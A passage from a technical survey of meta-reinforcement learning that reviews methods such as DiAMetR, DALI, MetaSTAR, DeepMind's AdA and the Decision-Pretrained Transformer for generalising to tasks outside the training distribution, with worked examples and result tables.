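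This may help with tasks outside the support, because the agent can at least recognise that its training no longer applies. But it learns how to respond from the unfamiliar situations it met in training. If trying something new was always harmless there, it will probably learn to explore, which could be a mistake in a task where one wrong action breaks the robot. If the ensemble members all make the same error, the agent gets no warning.

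Caution also has drawbacks. The conservative gambler, for example, never tried the unfamiliar arm. Among later methods, ExpGen responds to disagreement by starting to explore, while NEUBAY ends its imagined run. Adding a penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY gave mixed results, which suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the task.

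## Simulated robots tested on tasks outside the training range

Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated point robot to find a hidden goal on a plane. The robot got a reward of 1 when it was close to the goal. It had two episodes of 60 steps in each task, so it could search in the first and go straight to the goal in the second. In training, the goal was within 0.5 of the centre. In the tests, it was in one of four rings just outside this circle, the nearest from 0.5 to 0.55 and the furthest from 0.65 to 0.7.

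RL² and VariBAD learned to find goals inside the circle but did worse the further outside it the goal was. This is expected if the training distribution has become the agent's prior, because the agent then has no reason to search beyond the circle.

More exploration in training did not solve the problem. HyperX gives the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but the agent also failed to adapt to the outer rings. Ajay and colleagues explain that HyperX still trains the agent to do well only on the training tasks. The agent may visit places outside the circle, but it never finds a goal there, so it doesn't learn to search them.

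In a milder version of the test, the training goals could be at any distance from the centre but were mostly close to it. About 8% were more than 0.5 away, and fewer than 1% were in the furthest ring. The test tasks could therefore occur in training, but only rarely. Ajay and colleagues ran both versions in several environments. The table gives the ranges for the version in which the test tasks never occur in training.

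| Robot | What varies | Training range | Furthest test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, wheeled robot or four-legged "ant" | Distance of the goal | 0–0.5 | 0.65–0.7 |
| Point in wind | Wind speed | 0–0.05 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Gripper that has to touch an object | Distance of the object | 0–0.1 | 0.18–0.2 |
| Arm that pushes a block | Distance of the target | 0–0.5 | 0.9–1.0 |

### What no learner can do

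In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) say that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information. They don't prove this, but a short argument shows why it is true.

Suppose a delivery robot has trained only in buildings with a blue sign at the entrance, and a new building has a red sign. In world A, room 1 of every red building is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. The two worlds produce the same training data, so any learning method ends up with the same policy in both. If that policy turns left, it is correct in A and wrong in B. If the two worlds are equally likely, no method can choose the correct first turn more than half the time. With $k$ equally likely candidates for the correct action, the limit is $1/k$, and more training in blue buildings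 doesn't change it.

This limit applies only until the agent learns something about the new task. A robot that turns the wrong way can often turn round and try the other side. But if it gets a reward only after 20 correct left or right turns in a row, and nothing before then shows whether a turn was correct, it has about a million possible routes to search. No learner can shorten that search without some reason to think certain routes are more likely to be correct. A method that reliably does well outside the training range must therefore assume something about how new tasks resemble old ones, even if its designers don't state the assumption.

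### DiAMetR: several policies for several amounts of shift

Ajay and colleagues developed DiAMetR, a method that assumes new tasks differ from each other in the same way as the training tasks, but possibly by more.

Let $p$ be the distribution of training tasks, $q$ a possible distribution of test tasks, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ a measure of how far apart they are, such as the KL divergence. Regret here is the return lost relative to a policy that knows the task. For a given amount of shift $\epsilon$, the robust policy solves

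$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{q \,:\, D(p\,\|\,q) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim q}\left[\text{Regret}(\pi, M)\right]$$

The policy has to do as well as possible under the worst distribution within the limit. With $\epsilon = 0$, $p$ is the only distribution allowed, so the problem is ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. A larger $\epsilon$ lets $q$ include more distant tasks. But $q$ can't drop any training task completely, because this would make the KL divergence infinite, so a robust policy still has to handle the original tasks.

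A minimax objective usually makes an agent cautious about trying unfamiliar actions. Here the policy can adapt during the test, so training it for the worst case makes it search more widely.

Nobody knows in advance how large the shift will be, so DiAMetR trains several policies and chooses between them later:

1. Train an RL² agent on the training tasks and store its experience.
2. Train an encoder and a decoder on this experience, much as in VariBAD. For the wind task, the decoder predicts transitions instead of rewards. Codes from a standard Gaussian represent the training tasks.
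3. For each of several values of $\epsilon$, train another RL² agent on imaginary tasks. Meanwhile, shift the distribution of codes towards tasks in which this agent earns little, with a penalty that keeps the KL divergence below $\epsilon$.
4. At test time, treat the agents as the arms of a bandit. Each pull runs one agent through one new task, and Thompson sampling uses the returns so far to choose the next agent.

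As a rough example for step 3, suppose a code has only one number. Doubling its standard deviation from 1 to 2 gives a KL divergence of $\ln 2 + \tfrac18 - \tfrac12$, or about 0.32. The share of codes more than 2 away from the centre rises from 5% to 32%, so the agent gets much more practice on unusual tasks. If training already includes the unusual tasks, as in the milder version of the test, DiAMetR needs no decoder and only changes how often each training task occurs.

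The imaginary tasks are useful only if the decoder gives sensible results for codes not encountered in training, so Ajay and colleagues built structure into their decoders. The reward decoder turns the code into a position and gives a high reward near it. The decoder for the wind task adds a constant push to the ordinary movement. An unusual code therefore still produces a task with a single goal or a steady wind. When they replaced the reward decoder with a standard network that lacked this structure, performance on the test tasks fell.

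The method's objective is defined in terms of high regret, but the program selects tasks with low return. These are equivalent only if the best possible return is the same in every task. Otherwise, the program may spend much of the training on goals so far away that even an agent that knew the task would earn little.

DiAMetR did at least as well as RL², VariBAD and HyperX in all the environments, on both the training distribution and the shifted ones. As the shift grew, its returns fell much more slowly than theirs. Each result is an average over four training runs.

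### The price of robustness

An agent that prepares for distant goals wastes time if all the goals are near. Ajay and colleagues calculate this wasted time in a simple model in which the agent visits one place per episode until it finds the goal and returns there in every later episode. If the agent visits the goal's location with probability $d$ in each episode, it needs $1/d$ episodes on average to find the goal, and this number is the regret. The problem is the same as the guessing game for an agent without memory, so the square-root rule again gives the best policy.

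Suppose there are 50 inner and 50 outer places, and 1% of the training goals are in outer places. A policy optimal for this distribution makes about 9% of its visits to outer places. A policy optimal for 20% of goals being in outer places makes a third of its visits there, and one optimal for 50% makes half. The table gives the average number of episodes each policy needs to find the goal.

| Share of outer goals that the policy prepares for | Actual share 1% | Actual share 20% | Actual share 50% |
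|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 154 | 301 |
| 20% | 76 | 90 | 113 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The most robust policy needs two thirds more episodes than the ordinary policy when there is no shift, but only a third as many as the ordinary policy when half the goals are in outer places.

Proposition 4.1 of the paper covers the general case. Let $u$ be the actual share of outer goals, $v$ the share that the policy prepares for, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of inner and outer places. The extra regret from preparing for the wrong share is

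$$\left(c + \frac1c - 2\right)\sqrt{u(1-u)\,n_0 n_1}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{u(1-v)}{v(1-u)}}$$

This is zero when $u = v$ and grows if the policy prepares for too much shift or too little. For $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.01$ it is about 64, the difference between 154 and 90 in the table. If no training goal is in an outer place, an ordinary policy never goes there, so $v = 0$ and its regret is infinite. If training already covers all places evenly, robustness has no benefit.

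The formula also shows that a few policies can cover a wide range of shifts. If the actual share is 20%, a policy that prepares for 10% needs 93 episodes on average, only three more than the best policy.

In the experiments, the policy with the largest $\epsilon$ also did worse than the others when the shift was small, and choosing a policy at test time generally worked better than fixing a medium or large $\epsilon$ in advance. But in a version of the ant task where the reward increased steadily as the ant approached the goal, a medium $\epsilon$ worked as well as choosing at test time, and DiAMetR's advantage over the other methods was smaller. This makes sense, because an ant that can tell whether it is getting closer needs a good search strategy less.

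But DiAMetR used 250 test tasks to select a policy, which for the point robot is $250 \times 2 \times 60$, or 30,000 steps. This is reasonable for a company about to send robots to hundreds of similar buildings, but it doesn't help a robot that has to make one delivery in one unusual building. The method also relies on the test distribution staying the same during selection.

The best set of policies also depends on the type of shift. Ajay and colleagues trained policies for separate rings with little overlap. These policies found the goal nearly every time when each test used goals from a single ring. But when the test goals were spread over the whole circle out to a larger radius, the separate policies did no better than RL², and the original overlapping policies did best.

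### Extrapolating from one known context

An agent may know its context and have an equation for how the physics depends on it. For example, a robot may know the weight of its parcel and how that weight affects its acceleration. Chapman and colleagues use this knowledge to train an agent for many contexts with data from a single context $c_0$.

Their method starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy:

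$$Q(s,a,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s', a', c)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. In a new context $c_0 + \Delta c$, the agent would reach a different state and get a different reward. Chapman and colleagues estimate both from the derivatives at $c_0$:

$$\bar s' = s' + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,\Delta c, \qquad \bar r = r + \frac{\partial r}{\partial c}\,\Delta c + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,\Delta c$$

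The Bellman equation with these estimates is called the context-enhanced Bellman equation (CEBE). During training, the program takes a recorded step, picks a random $\Delta c$ and replaces the recorded outcome with the estimated one. The agent then learns from the altered step as if it had happened in the new context.

One of the test environments is simple enough to check by hand. In one dimension, the agent's next position is $s + a + c$, and its reward is the next position times $c$. If the agent reaches position 2 with $c_0 = 0.5$, its reward is 1. With $c = 0.6$, it would have reached 2.1 and earned $2.1 \times 0.6 = 1.26$. The estimate is $1 + 2 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.25$, an error of 0.01. With $c = 0.7$, the true reward is 1.54 and the estimate is 1.50, an error of 0.04, so doubling the distance from $c_0$ quadruples the error.

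Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in $Q$ also grows with the square of the distance. They confirm this by computing $Q$ exactly on a small grid in which the agent may slip and fall off a cliff. If the error in $Q$ is less than $\delta$ for every policy considered, the best policy for the approximate equation is within $2\delta$ of the best for the true one.

However, the proof requires a low discount factor. For deterministic transitions and a small $\Delta c$, $\gamma$ has to be below about $1/(G(1+L))$, where $G$ limits how fast the next state can change with the current state, action and context, and $L$ limits how fast the policy's actions can change. If $G = L = 1$, $\gamma$ has to be below 1/2, so the agent would give little weight to rewards more than a few steps away. $G$ is at least 1 in any task where the agent's position carries over from one step to the next. The theorem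 doesn't cover many realistic long-horizon problems, though the method may still work on them.

In continuous-control experiments, Chapman and colleagues compared CEBE training with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomisation, which collects real data from nearby contexts. On a pendulum with changing gravity and a changing target, CEBE training and domain randomisation both consistently did better than ordinary training, and for some targets CEBE training did much better than domain randomisation. When the half-cheetah had to run at a given speed, both methods did nearly as well at speeds between 0 and 2 as in the training context. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best, so extrapolation hurt performance at those speeds.

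The method assumes that small changes in context have small, predictable effects. This rules out rewards like those in Ajay and colleagues' tests, where the robot gets 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. Moving the goal slightly doesn't change the reward at most positions, so the derivative there is zero and doesn't indicate where the reward would be in the new task.

### Inferring hidden physics

Often the agent doesn't know the context. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained an agent to work it out within a single episode. Their method, DALI, extends DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent behind MAMBA. An additional encoder turns a short window of recent observations and actions into a context code $z$. It learns by using the code to predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from the current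 observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, with the loss

$$\left\| o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, z) \right\|^2$$

If two environments differ in gravity, the code has to reflect the difference for the predictions to be accurate in both. One version of DALI also trains the code and Dreamer's internal state to predict each other.

Röder and colleagues tested DALI on a task in which a ball hangs from a cup by a string and the agent has to swing the ball into the cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training, and from either 0.98 to 4.9 or 14.7 to 19.6 in the tests outside the training range. The string was 0.15 to 0.45 long in training, and either 0.03 to 0.15 or 0.45 to 0.6 in those tests. Two other agents received the true gravity and string length as inputs.

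When gravity and string length were within the training range, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95. The table gives the scores for the other tests when the agent received measurements instead of images.

| Agent | One value outside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer with varied training, context hidden | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| DALI, context hidden | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| True context given, first design | 0.57 | 0.23 |
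| True context given, second design | 0.67 | 0.28 |

DALI scored 88% higher than Dreamer on tasks outside the training range, and 96% higher when the agents received images, but Dreamer's scores were low. Scores also varied so much between runs that a randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen Dreamer run only a little more than 60% of the time.

DALI did better than agents that knew the true context. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents overfit to the training values. Knowing that gravity is 19.6 doesn't help an agent that hasn't learned how to use values like that.

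Another possible reason is that the time a small pendulum swing takes depends on the ratio of string length to gravity. A string of 0.6 under a gravity of 19.6 swings at the same rate as one of 0.3 under normal gravity. If the encoder has learned the rate of swing, this combination would resemble its training tasks even though both values are outside the training range. Some evidence for this comes from DALI's code, which has eight numbers. When Röder and colleagues changed the most influential one, the ball in the agent's imagined future moved as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger.

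DALI's advantage was much smaller for a walking robot whose gravity and motor strength varied. With measurements as input, DALI scored 0.78 outside the training range, while Dreamer and the better of the agents given the true context both scored 0.75. With images as input, an agent given the true context did best, scoring 0.78 to DALI's 0.76.

DALI assumes that a short stretch of experience reveals the context. Röder and colleagues prove that this holds if the dynamics change smoothly with the context, the agent explores enough, and its movements soon become nearly independent of earlier ones. But their theorem only concerns how much information the code contains, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy will respond well to a code it has never received.

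### Inferring the task from recordings

Offline meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recordings of many tasks, adds a second kind of shift. If the recordings in each building come from a robot that already knew the way, an encoder can tell the buildings apart by where the robot drove, without learning anything about the buildings themselves. A new agent that doesn't know the way will drive differently, so the encoder may infer the wrong task.

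*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called MetaSTAR to avoid this. A transformer learns to predict how the environment will respond to each action, and the same network produces the task code. Training also makes codes from the same task more similar and codes from different tasks less similar. The policy then trains on recorded experience and experience generated by the learned model, with a penalty on high value estimates for actions that the recordings do not cover.

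The recordings make a large difference when rewards are rare. In a task where a point robot has to find a goal, the earlier method UNICORN scored 40 when it inferred the task from recordings and 6 when it had to collect its own experience. MetaSTAR's score fell less, from 42 to 21.

Qian and colleagues also prove that if the average error in the predicted dynamics, measured as a KL divergence, is at most $\varepsilon$, then the distributions of codes from two different recorded policies in the same task are less than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ apart in total variation distance. However, the training loss stops pushing this divergence down once it is below 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is 1.41, more than the largest possible distance, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the codes are independent of which policy made the recordings.

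For the tests outside the training distribution, Qian and colleagues divided the tasks by goal, such as the direction an ant has to run. The table compares MetaSTAR's return in the last test episode with that of the best of four earlier methods, which may differ between columns. Higher returns are better.

| Task | MetaSTAR, familiar goals | Best earlier method, familiar goals | MetaSTAR, unfamiliar goals | Best earlier method, unfamiliar goals |
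|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 269 | 200 | 59 | About 0 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | −53 | −68 | −107 | −110 |
| Half-cheetah, speed, rare rewards | 269 | 240 | 142 | 135 |
| Point robot, rare rewards | 36 | 17 | 7 | 10 |

MetaSTAR did best in all four tasks when the goals were familiar. With unfamiliar goals, it had a clear advantage only for the ant, and even there its return fell by more than three quarters. The differences for the half-cheetah are small compared with the variation between the three training runs, and on the point robot an earlier method, CORRO, scored higher. A task code that doesn't depend on the recorded behaviour helps the agent recognise the task, but the agent also needs a policy that works in that task. MetaSTAR relies on imagined experience based on the training tasks to train such a policy, which seems to be only partly effective when the goals are new.

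### Continuing to train in the new task

In the unfamiliar tasks, MetaSTAR reached a return that was high for this method within the first of five episodes, then stayed at about the same level. Its weights were fixed, so it could improve only by revising its task code. An agent that keeps updating its weights can in principle go on improving, even if the new task is unlike any it trained on.

A few updates are usually not enough to adapt a trained policy to new tasks. Ajay and colleagues let RL², VariBAD and HyperX train in 10 rounds on the same 250 test tasks that DiAMetR used to choose a policy, but the three methods' performance hardly changed. This is not surprising, since their original training had taken 1,500 rounds of the same size.

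Ajay and colleagues also trained Soft Actor-Critic, which updates its weights without meta-learning, on five of the point robot's test tasks. It needed more than a million steps to solve them, whether it started from scratch or had been pretrained on the training tasks. DiAMetR needed 30,000 steps to choose a policy, which could then find the goal in a new task within one episode of 60 steps.

That comparison favours DiAMetR because its decoder could represent the test tasks. If the robot had to visit two goals in a fixed order, none of the imaginary tasks would resemble the real one, and the bandit could only choose the least bad of several unsuitable policies. Soft Actor-Critic doesn't depend on the new task resembling the old ones, but it can learn only if it finds a reward, and random exploration would very rarely find one in the example with 20 turns.

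## Agents trained on very large sets of generated tasks

One way to deal with tasks outside the training range is to widen the range until few tasks fall outside it. If a program can generate billions of different tasks, almost any new task should resemble some that the agent has practised, and the agent only needs to work out which ones. The best-known test of this idea is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023). AdA is an older system, but its developers varied network size, memory length and the supply of tasks separately, so their results still help to show what a large supply of tasks contributes.

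### A generator of tasks

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. In the first version of XLand, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a task combined a game, a world and any other players. The world is the terrain and its objects, and the game sets the goal. In XLand 2.0, objects come in four shapes and three colours, and a goal is a simple relation, such as the player holding a black cube. The agent earns reward for every step the goal holds, so it earns more by reaching the goal sooner.

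XLand 2.0 adds production rules. When a rule's condition becomes true, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, those objects disappear and others take their place. To build a task, the generator picks a goal at random and adds a chain of rules that the agent has to trigger in order. It then adds objects that serve no purpose and dead-end rules that can destroy something the agent needs. Finally, it hides a random part of the rules from the agent.

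Hidden rules make the task a partially observed problem. In a hand-made task called 3 Spheres Jumbled, only one of three spheres produces the goal object when picked up, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per episode. The best agent succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first episode. In the second, it repeats its choice if that worked and otherwise tries another sphere, which raises the probability to 2/3. In the third, it is certain to succeed.

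The generator can produce at least $10^{40}$ different tasks. Bauer and colleagues created pools of tasks in advance. The largest pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to give 25 billion tasks.

### Memory, task selection and a teacher

AdA learns the same way as RL², with a memory that carries over from one episode to the next. In training, it had one to six episodes (which the paper calls trials) in each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its developers changed three things to make this work on a large scale.

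The first change was to use a transformer as the memory. A recurrent network must compress everything it may need later into one hidden state. A transformer keeps a record of earlier steps and uses attention to pick out those relevant to the current step, such as when two objects met and vanished. The main version of AdA could draw on about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest episodes. A plain recurrent network did not learn to adapt in XLand, but adding attention to it removed most of the transformer's advantage.

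The second change was the selection of training tasks. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of finding the useful ones:

- No-op filtering runs each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that does nothing. It keeps the task if the agent's results vary, differ enough from those of doing nothing, and are not already too good.
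- Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest fitness, and the agent trains only on these. Fitness is the average size of the error $|r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t|$ in the last episode, where $v_t$ is the agent's estimate at step $t$ of the return still to come.

If the agent expects 5 more points, earns 1 and then expects 9 more, the error is 5 (with $\gamma = 1$). Errors in early episodes are normal, because the agent is still exploring. A large error in the last episode suggests that the agent has not mastered the task.

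Both methods did much better than choosing tasks at random, and replay did best, especially when the agent had many episodes. The selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method selects for complexity directly. Selection should also skew the agent's prior, which comes from the training distribution, towards harder tasks than the generator usually produces. AdA's test tasks came from the generator without this selection, so the benefit of training on selected tasks must have outweighed the harm from the skewed prior.

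Researchers are still working on how to select training tasks. Running the agent on every candidate task takes a lot of computation, so *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses earlier results to predict which tasks to choose next.

The third change was distillation, in which a new network learns partly by copying a trained one. For the first four billion steps of training, AdA was penalised for the KL divergence between its action probabilities and those of a smaller teacher. A transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when both learned from scratch, but clearly better when both started with a teacher. Even a student the same size as its teacher did much better than the teacher after the same total experience. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks pick up poor features early in training and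 that a teacher helps the student avoid them.

### Scores over repeated episodes

The main test used 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with games and terrain that did not appear in training. Bauer and colleagues divided each score by the best result of a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. They recorded only the score from the last episode, so an agent given several episodes could use the earlier ones to experiment.

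AdA scored higher with more episodes on over 80% of the tasks. Its scores rose most between the first and second episodes and kept rising until the thirteenth. AdA also did as well in a single episode as an agent trained only for single episodes, so learning to adapt did not harm its zero-shot performance.

The developers also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. Both the people and AdA improved over repeated episodes, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. AdA also scored higher, but that difference is less informative than the improvement, because some players reported a lagging display and several tasks required very precise control.

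AdA's first-episode scores were the same whether it had one episode or eight, even though it receives the number of remaining episodes as an input. The theory might suggest a difference, since a delivery robot should try an unmarked door only if enough deliveries remain to make use of a shortcut. Bauer and colleagues say that AdA's behaviour may be optimal in XLand. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, for example, the best first move is the same in both cases. The behaviour may also be a result of the training, which counted the rewards from every episode and discounted later ones.

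### What larger networks and more tasks contribute

| What varied | Range | Effect on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the transformer | 6 to 265 million weights | Higher scores, especially with many episodes |
| Length of the memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially with many episodes |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with the larger pool, above all for the larger network |
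| Most episodes per training task | 6 or 24 | Improvement continues for longer |

Larger networks and longer memories helped most on the tasks where the agent did worst. But a larger network needs more computation per step, and for the same total computation, scores peaked at about 57 million weights.

An agent trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. An agent trained on up to 24 kept improving in tests that lasted more than half an hour, particularly if it also had a longer memory. A longer memory without training on more episodes brought no benefit in these tests, because the agent had never needed the extra memory during training.

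Each agent trained for 25 billion steps, and the program spent at least 2,250 steps on every task it selected, so no agent can have trained on more than about 11 million tasks, or 6% of the smaller pool. The larger pool therefore cannot have helped by giving the agent more tasks to practise on. It more likely helped because its tasks were more varied, drawing on 50,000 worlds instead of 4,000 and 500,000 games instead of 50,000. With the smaller pool, 11 million tasks would use each world about 2,800 times, and a large network could memorise a good deal about it.

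Another experiment supports this explanation. Bauer and colleagues replaced the varied terrain with one empty room and 5,000 arrangements of objects, which kept the number of tasks roughly the same. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million weights did worse on new tasks than smaller networks did. With varied terrain, performance kept improving with size up to 75 million weights, the largest size tested. The agents in the two settings had different teachers, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference.

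### Learning to adapt from recordings

AdA's weights stay fixed during a test, and only the history in its memory changes. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for methods that adapt this way. "Context" here means the network's input, not the hidden variable that identifies a task.

RL² and AdA learn to adapt by acting in tasks and maximising reward. Two other methods instead train a transformer to predict the actions in recordings. The two differ in whose actions the transformer predicts.

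Algorithm Distillation (Laskin et al., 2022) trains a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm. The training data are recordings of a standard algorithm learning each training task, from its first attempts to skilled behaviour. The transformer learns to predict each action from the history before it. This history has to span many episodes, since the algorithm hardly improves within one. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty history and acts as the algorithm would when it began learning. As results accumulate, it predicts what the algorithm would do after such results, so its behaviour should improve.

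The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, from a 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues, imitates an expert who knows the task. Each training example consists of a current observation $o$, a set of earlier steps $C$ from the same task, and the expert's action $a^*$. The transformer learns to make $-\log \pi(a^*|o, C)$ small. It is not told the task, so the best it can do is average the experts for all the training tasks that fit the evidence:

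$$\pi(a|o, C) = \sum_M b(M)\, \pi^*_M(a|o)$$

Here $b(M)$ is the belief that the task is $M$, given what the transformer has seen, and $\pi^*_M$ is the expert for $M$. Drawing an action from this average is the same as posterior sampling, where the agent draws a task from the belief and does what that task's expert would do.

The method therefore has the weakness of posterior sampling. In the hall with four cells, the transformer would never read the floor plan, because the experts it imitates already know the destination. A transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation would read the plan if the algorithm it imitates had learned to do so, but it would also copy that algorithm's flawed behaviour. Luo and colleagues cite this copying as a reason to combine such models with planning.

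### Held-out tasks in recent work

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer with 928 million weights on 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and the heating of buildings. They added varying amounts of noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings covered poor situations as well as good ones, then labelled each step with the action the demonstrator would have taken.

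Earlier versions of the method mostly chose from a short list of actions, while these robots need continuous ones. A network that outputs a single Gaussian tends to average the experts' actions, so if half of them steer left of an obstacle and half steer right, it may steer into the obstacle. Vintix II uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards an action, so it can produce either choice but rarely the average.

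Polubarov and colleagues tested the agent on 46 other tasks from the same domains. A score of 0% means no better than random actions, and 100% means as good as the demonstrator. In the first test, the agent received 2,500 steps of demonstrations in the new task. It scored 102% in driving, 78% and 92% in two sets of tasks about energy use in buildings, and 100% in a set of control problems. In the second test, it started with no information and relied only on its own experience. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well as it had with demonstrations.

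The exceptions were Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects, and Bi-DexHands, where two robot hands work together. In Meta-World, five kinds of manipulation were held out of training. On familiar Meta-World tasks where only the goal position was new, the agent scored 85% without demonstrations. This was 3% more than REGENT, an earlier system that had received 100 expert episodes.

Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models still explore poorly at test time. One would expect this from the floor plan example, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. The researchers also showed that the agent's choice of action becomes more certain as it receives more demonstrations. They take this as a sign of posterior sampling, though a Bayes-optimal agent would become more certain too.

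These scores cannot be ranked against AdA's because the two papers use different tasks and define a perfect score differently. Other recent work focuses on how much compute memory requires. *METTA* (2026) reports that its agent takes much less compute to train than transformer-based ones, and that it searches more widely and repeats fewer routes across episodes when rewards are rare. Its test tasks come from the training distribution.

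### A threshold in the variety of tasks

On the half-circle, an exact optimiser with a few training goals could treat all other goals as impossible, but a neural network might not. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measures when a transformer stops behaving like such an optimiser, using a prediction problem where both behaviours have exact formulas.

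In each task, a hidden list of eight weights turns inputs into outputs, with some noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts the next output. It is trained on a fixed set of $M$ tasks, with fresh examples every time, and tested on new tasks whose weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

With only one weight $w$, the two exact rules are easy to compare. Let $x_j$ and $y_j$ be the inputs and outputs so far, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. A predictor that thinks only the training tasks $w_1, \dots, w_M$ exist takes their weighted average:

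$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i k_i w_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad k_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\Big)$$

A predictor whose prior covers all possible weights uses ridge regression:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the training weights were 0 and 1, the true weight is 2, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and the first example is $x = 1$, $y = 2$. The first rule gives 1.00 and can never give more, whatever the later examples are. The second gives 1.6 after the first example and 1.88 after four such examples.

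With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first rule, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the first rule. Training was meant to minimise the error on the training tasks, and the first rule does this best. The transformer generalised because it did not fully reach that optimum.

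Longer training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the first rule when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and closer to ridge regression when there were more than about 33,000. The threshold between these outcomes was only about 2,900 tasks for a smaller network. It also fell when training penalised large network weights more strongly, and it rose with the number of hidden weights in each task.

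One explanation is that a network generalises once it has too little capacity to memorise all the tasks, which fits the lower threshold for small networks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, instead found that separate parts of a small transformer learn to memorise and to generalise, and that the outcome depends on which part learns faster. Generalisation can be temporary if memorising is slower to learn but eventually takes over. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical number of tasks above which memorising never replaces generalising.

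*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds a similar shift under many training conditions, both in regression and in predicting draws from urns. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives the shift mathematically for a simplified transformer.

There is much less evidence for sequential decisions. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) tested a transformer on five new tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. Average returns rose as the number of training tasks increased from one to eight, then levelled off. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a planning agent, Skipper, performed steadily better outside its training distribution as the number of training tasks grew. Both results show that variety helps, but neither shows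 a threshold like the one in regression. To find one, researchers would have to fix the number of tasks, train for longer and check whether scores on new tasks rise or fall. PPO's score on new Maze levels fell during training when it had only 50 training levels, which hints at such a threshold, but PPO has no memory, so this may be ordinary overfitting.

A threshold could also be higher for decisions than for predictions. In regression, the examples don't depend on the network's predictions, so they can correct a wrong prior. But an agent with a wrong prior may never collect the evidence that would correct it, like the exact planner that never tried the better of two arms.

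### New combinations and new skills

AdA's 1,000 test tasks used shapes, colours, relations and types of rule that had all appeared in training, and only their combinations were new. The results show that an agent can learn to handle a vast number of combinations after practising on a tiny share of them, but the tests did not include new kinds of object or rule. Vintix II could not attempt tasks involving a new type of robot or machine, because it has a separate input and output network for each type and none for types it has not trained on.

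A task can require an unfamiliar skill even when its elements are familiar. In a hand-made task called Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects together, but either one vanishes if the agent lifts or touches it. The solution is to push them with a third object. People solved this task, but AdA did not. Bauer and colleagues explain that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

Generating more tasks is an inefficient way to teach rare skills. If one task in a billion required a tool, the pool of 25 billion would contain about 25 such tasks, and an agent that trained on 11 million tasks would probably see none of them. The selection methods may make this worse, because they favour tasks that the agent can already solve some of the time. No-op filtering rejects a task if the agent never scores in it, because the agent then does no better than a policy that does nothing. Prioritised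 replay is also likely to skip such a task, because an agent that expects no reward and gets none makes no prediction error.

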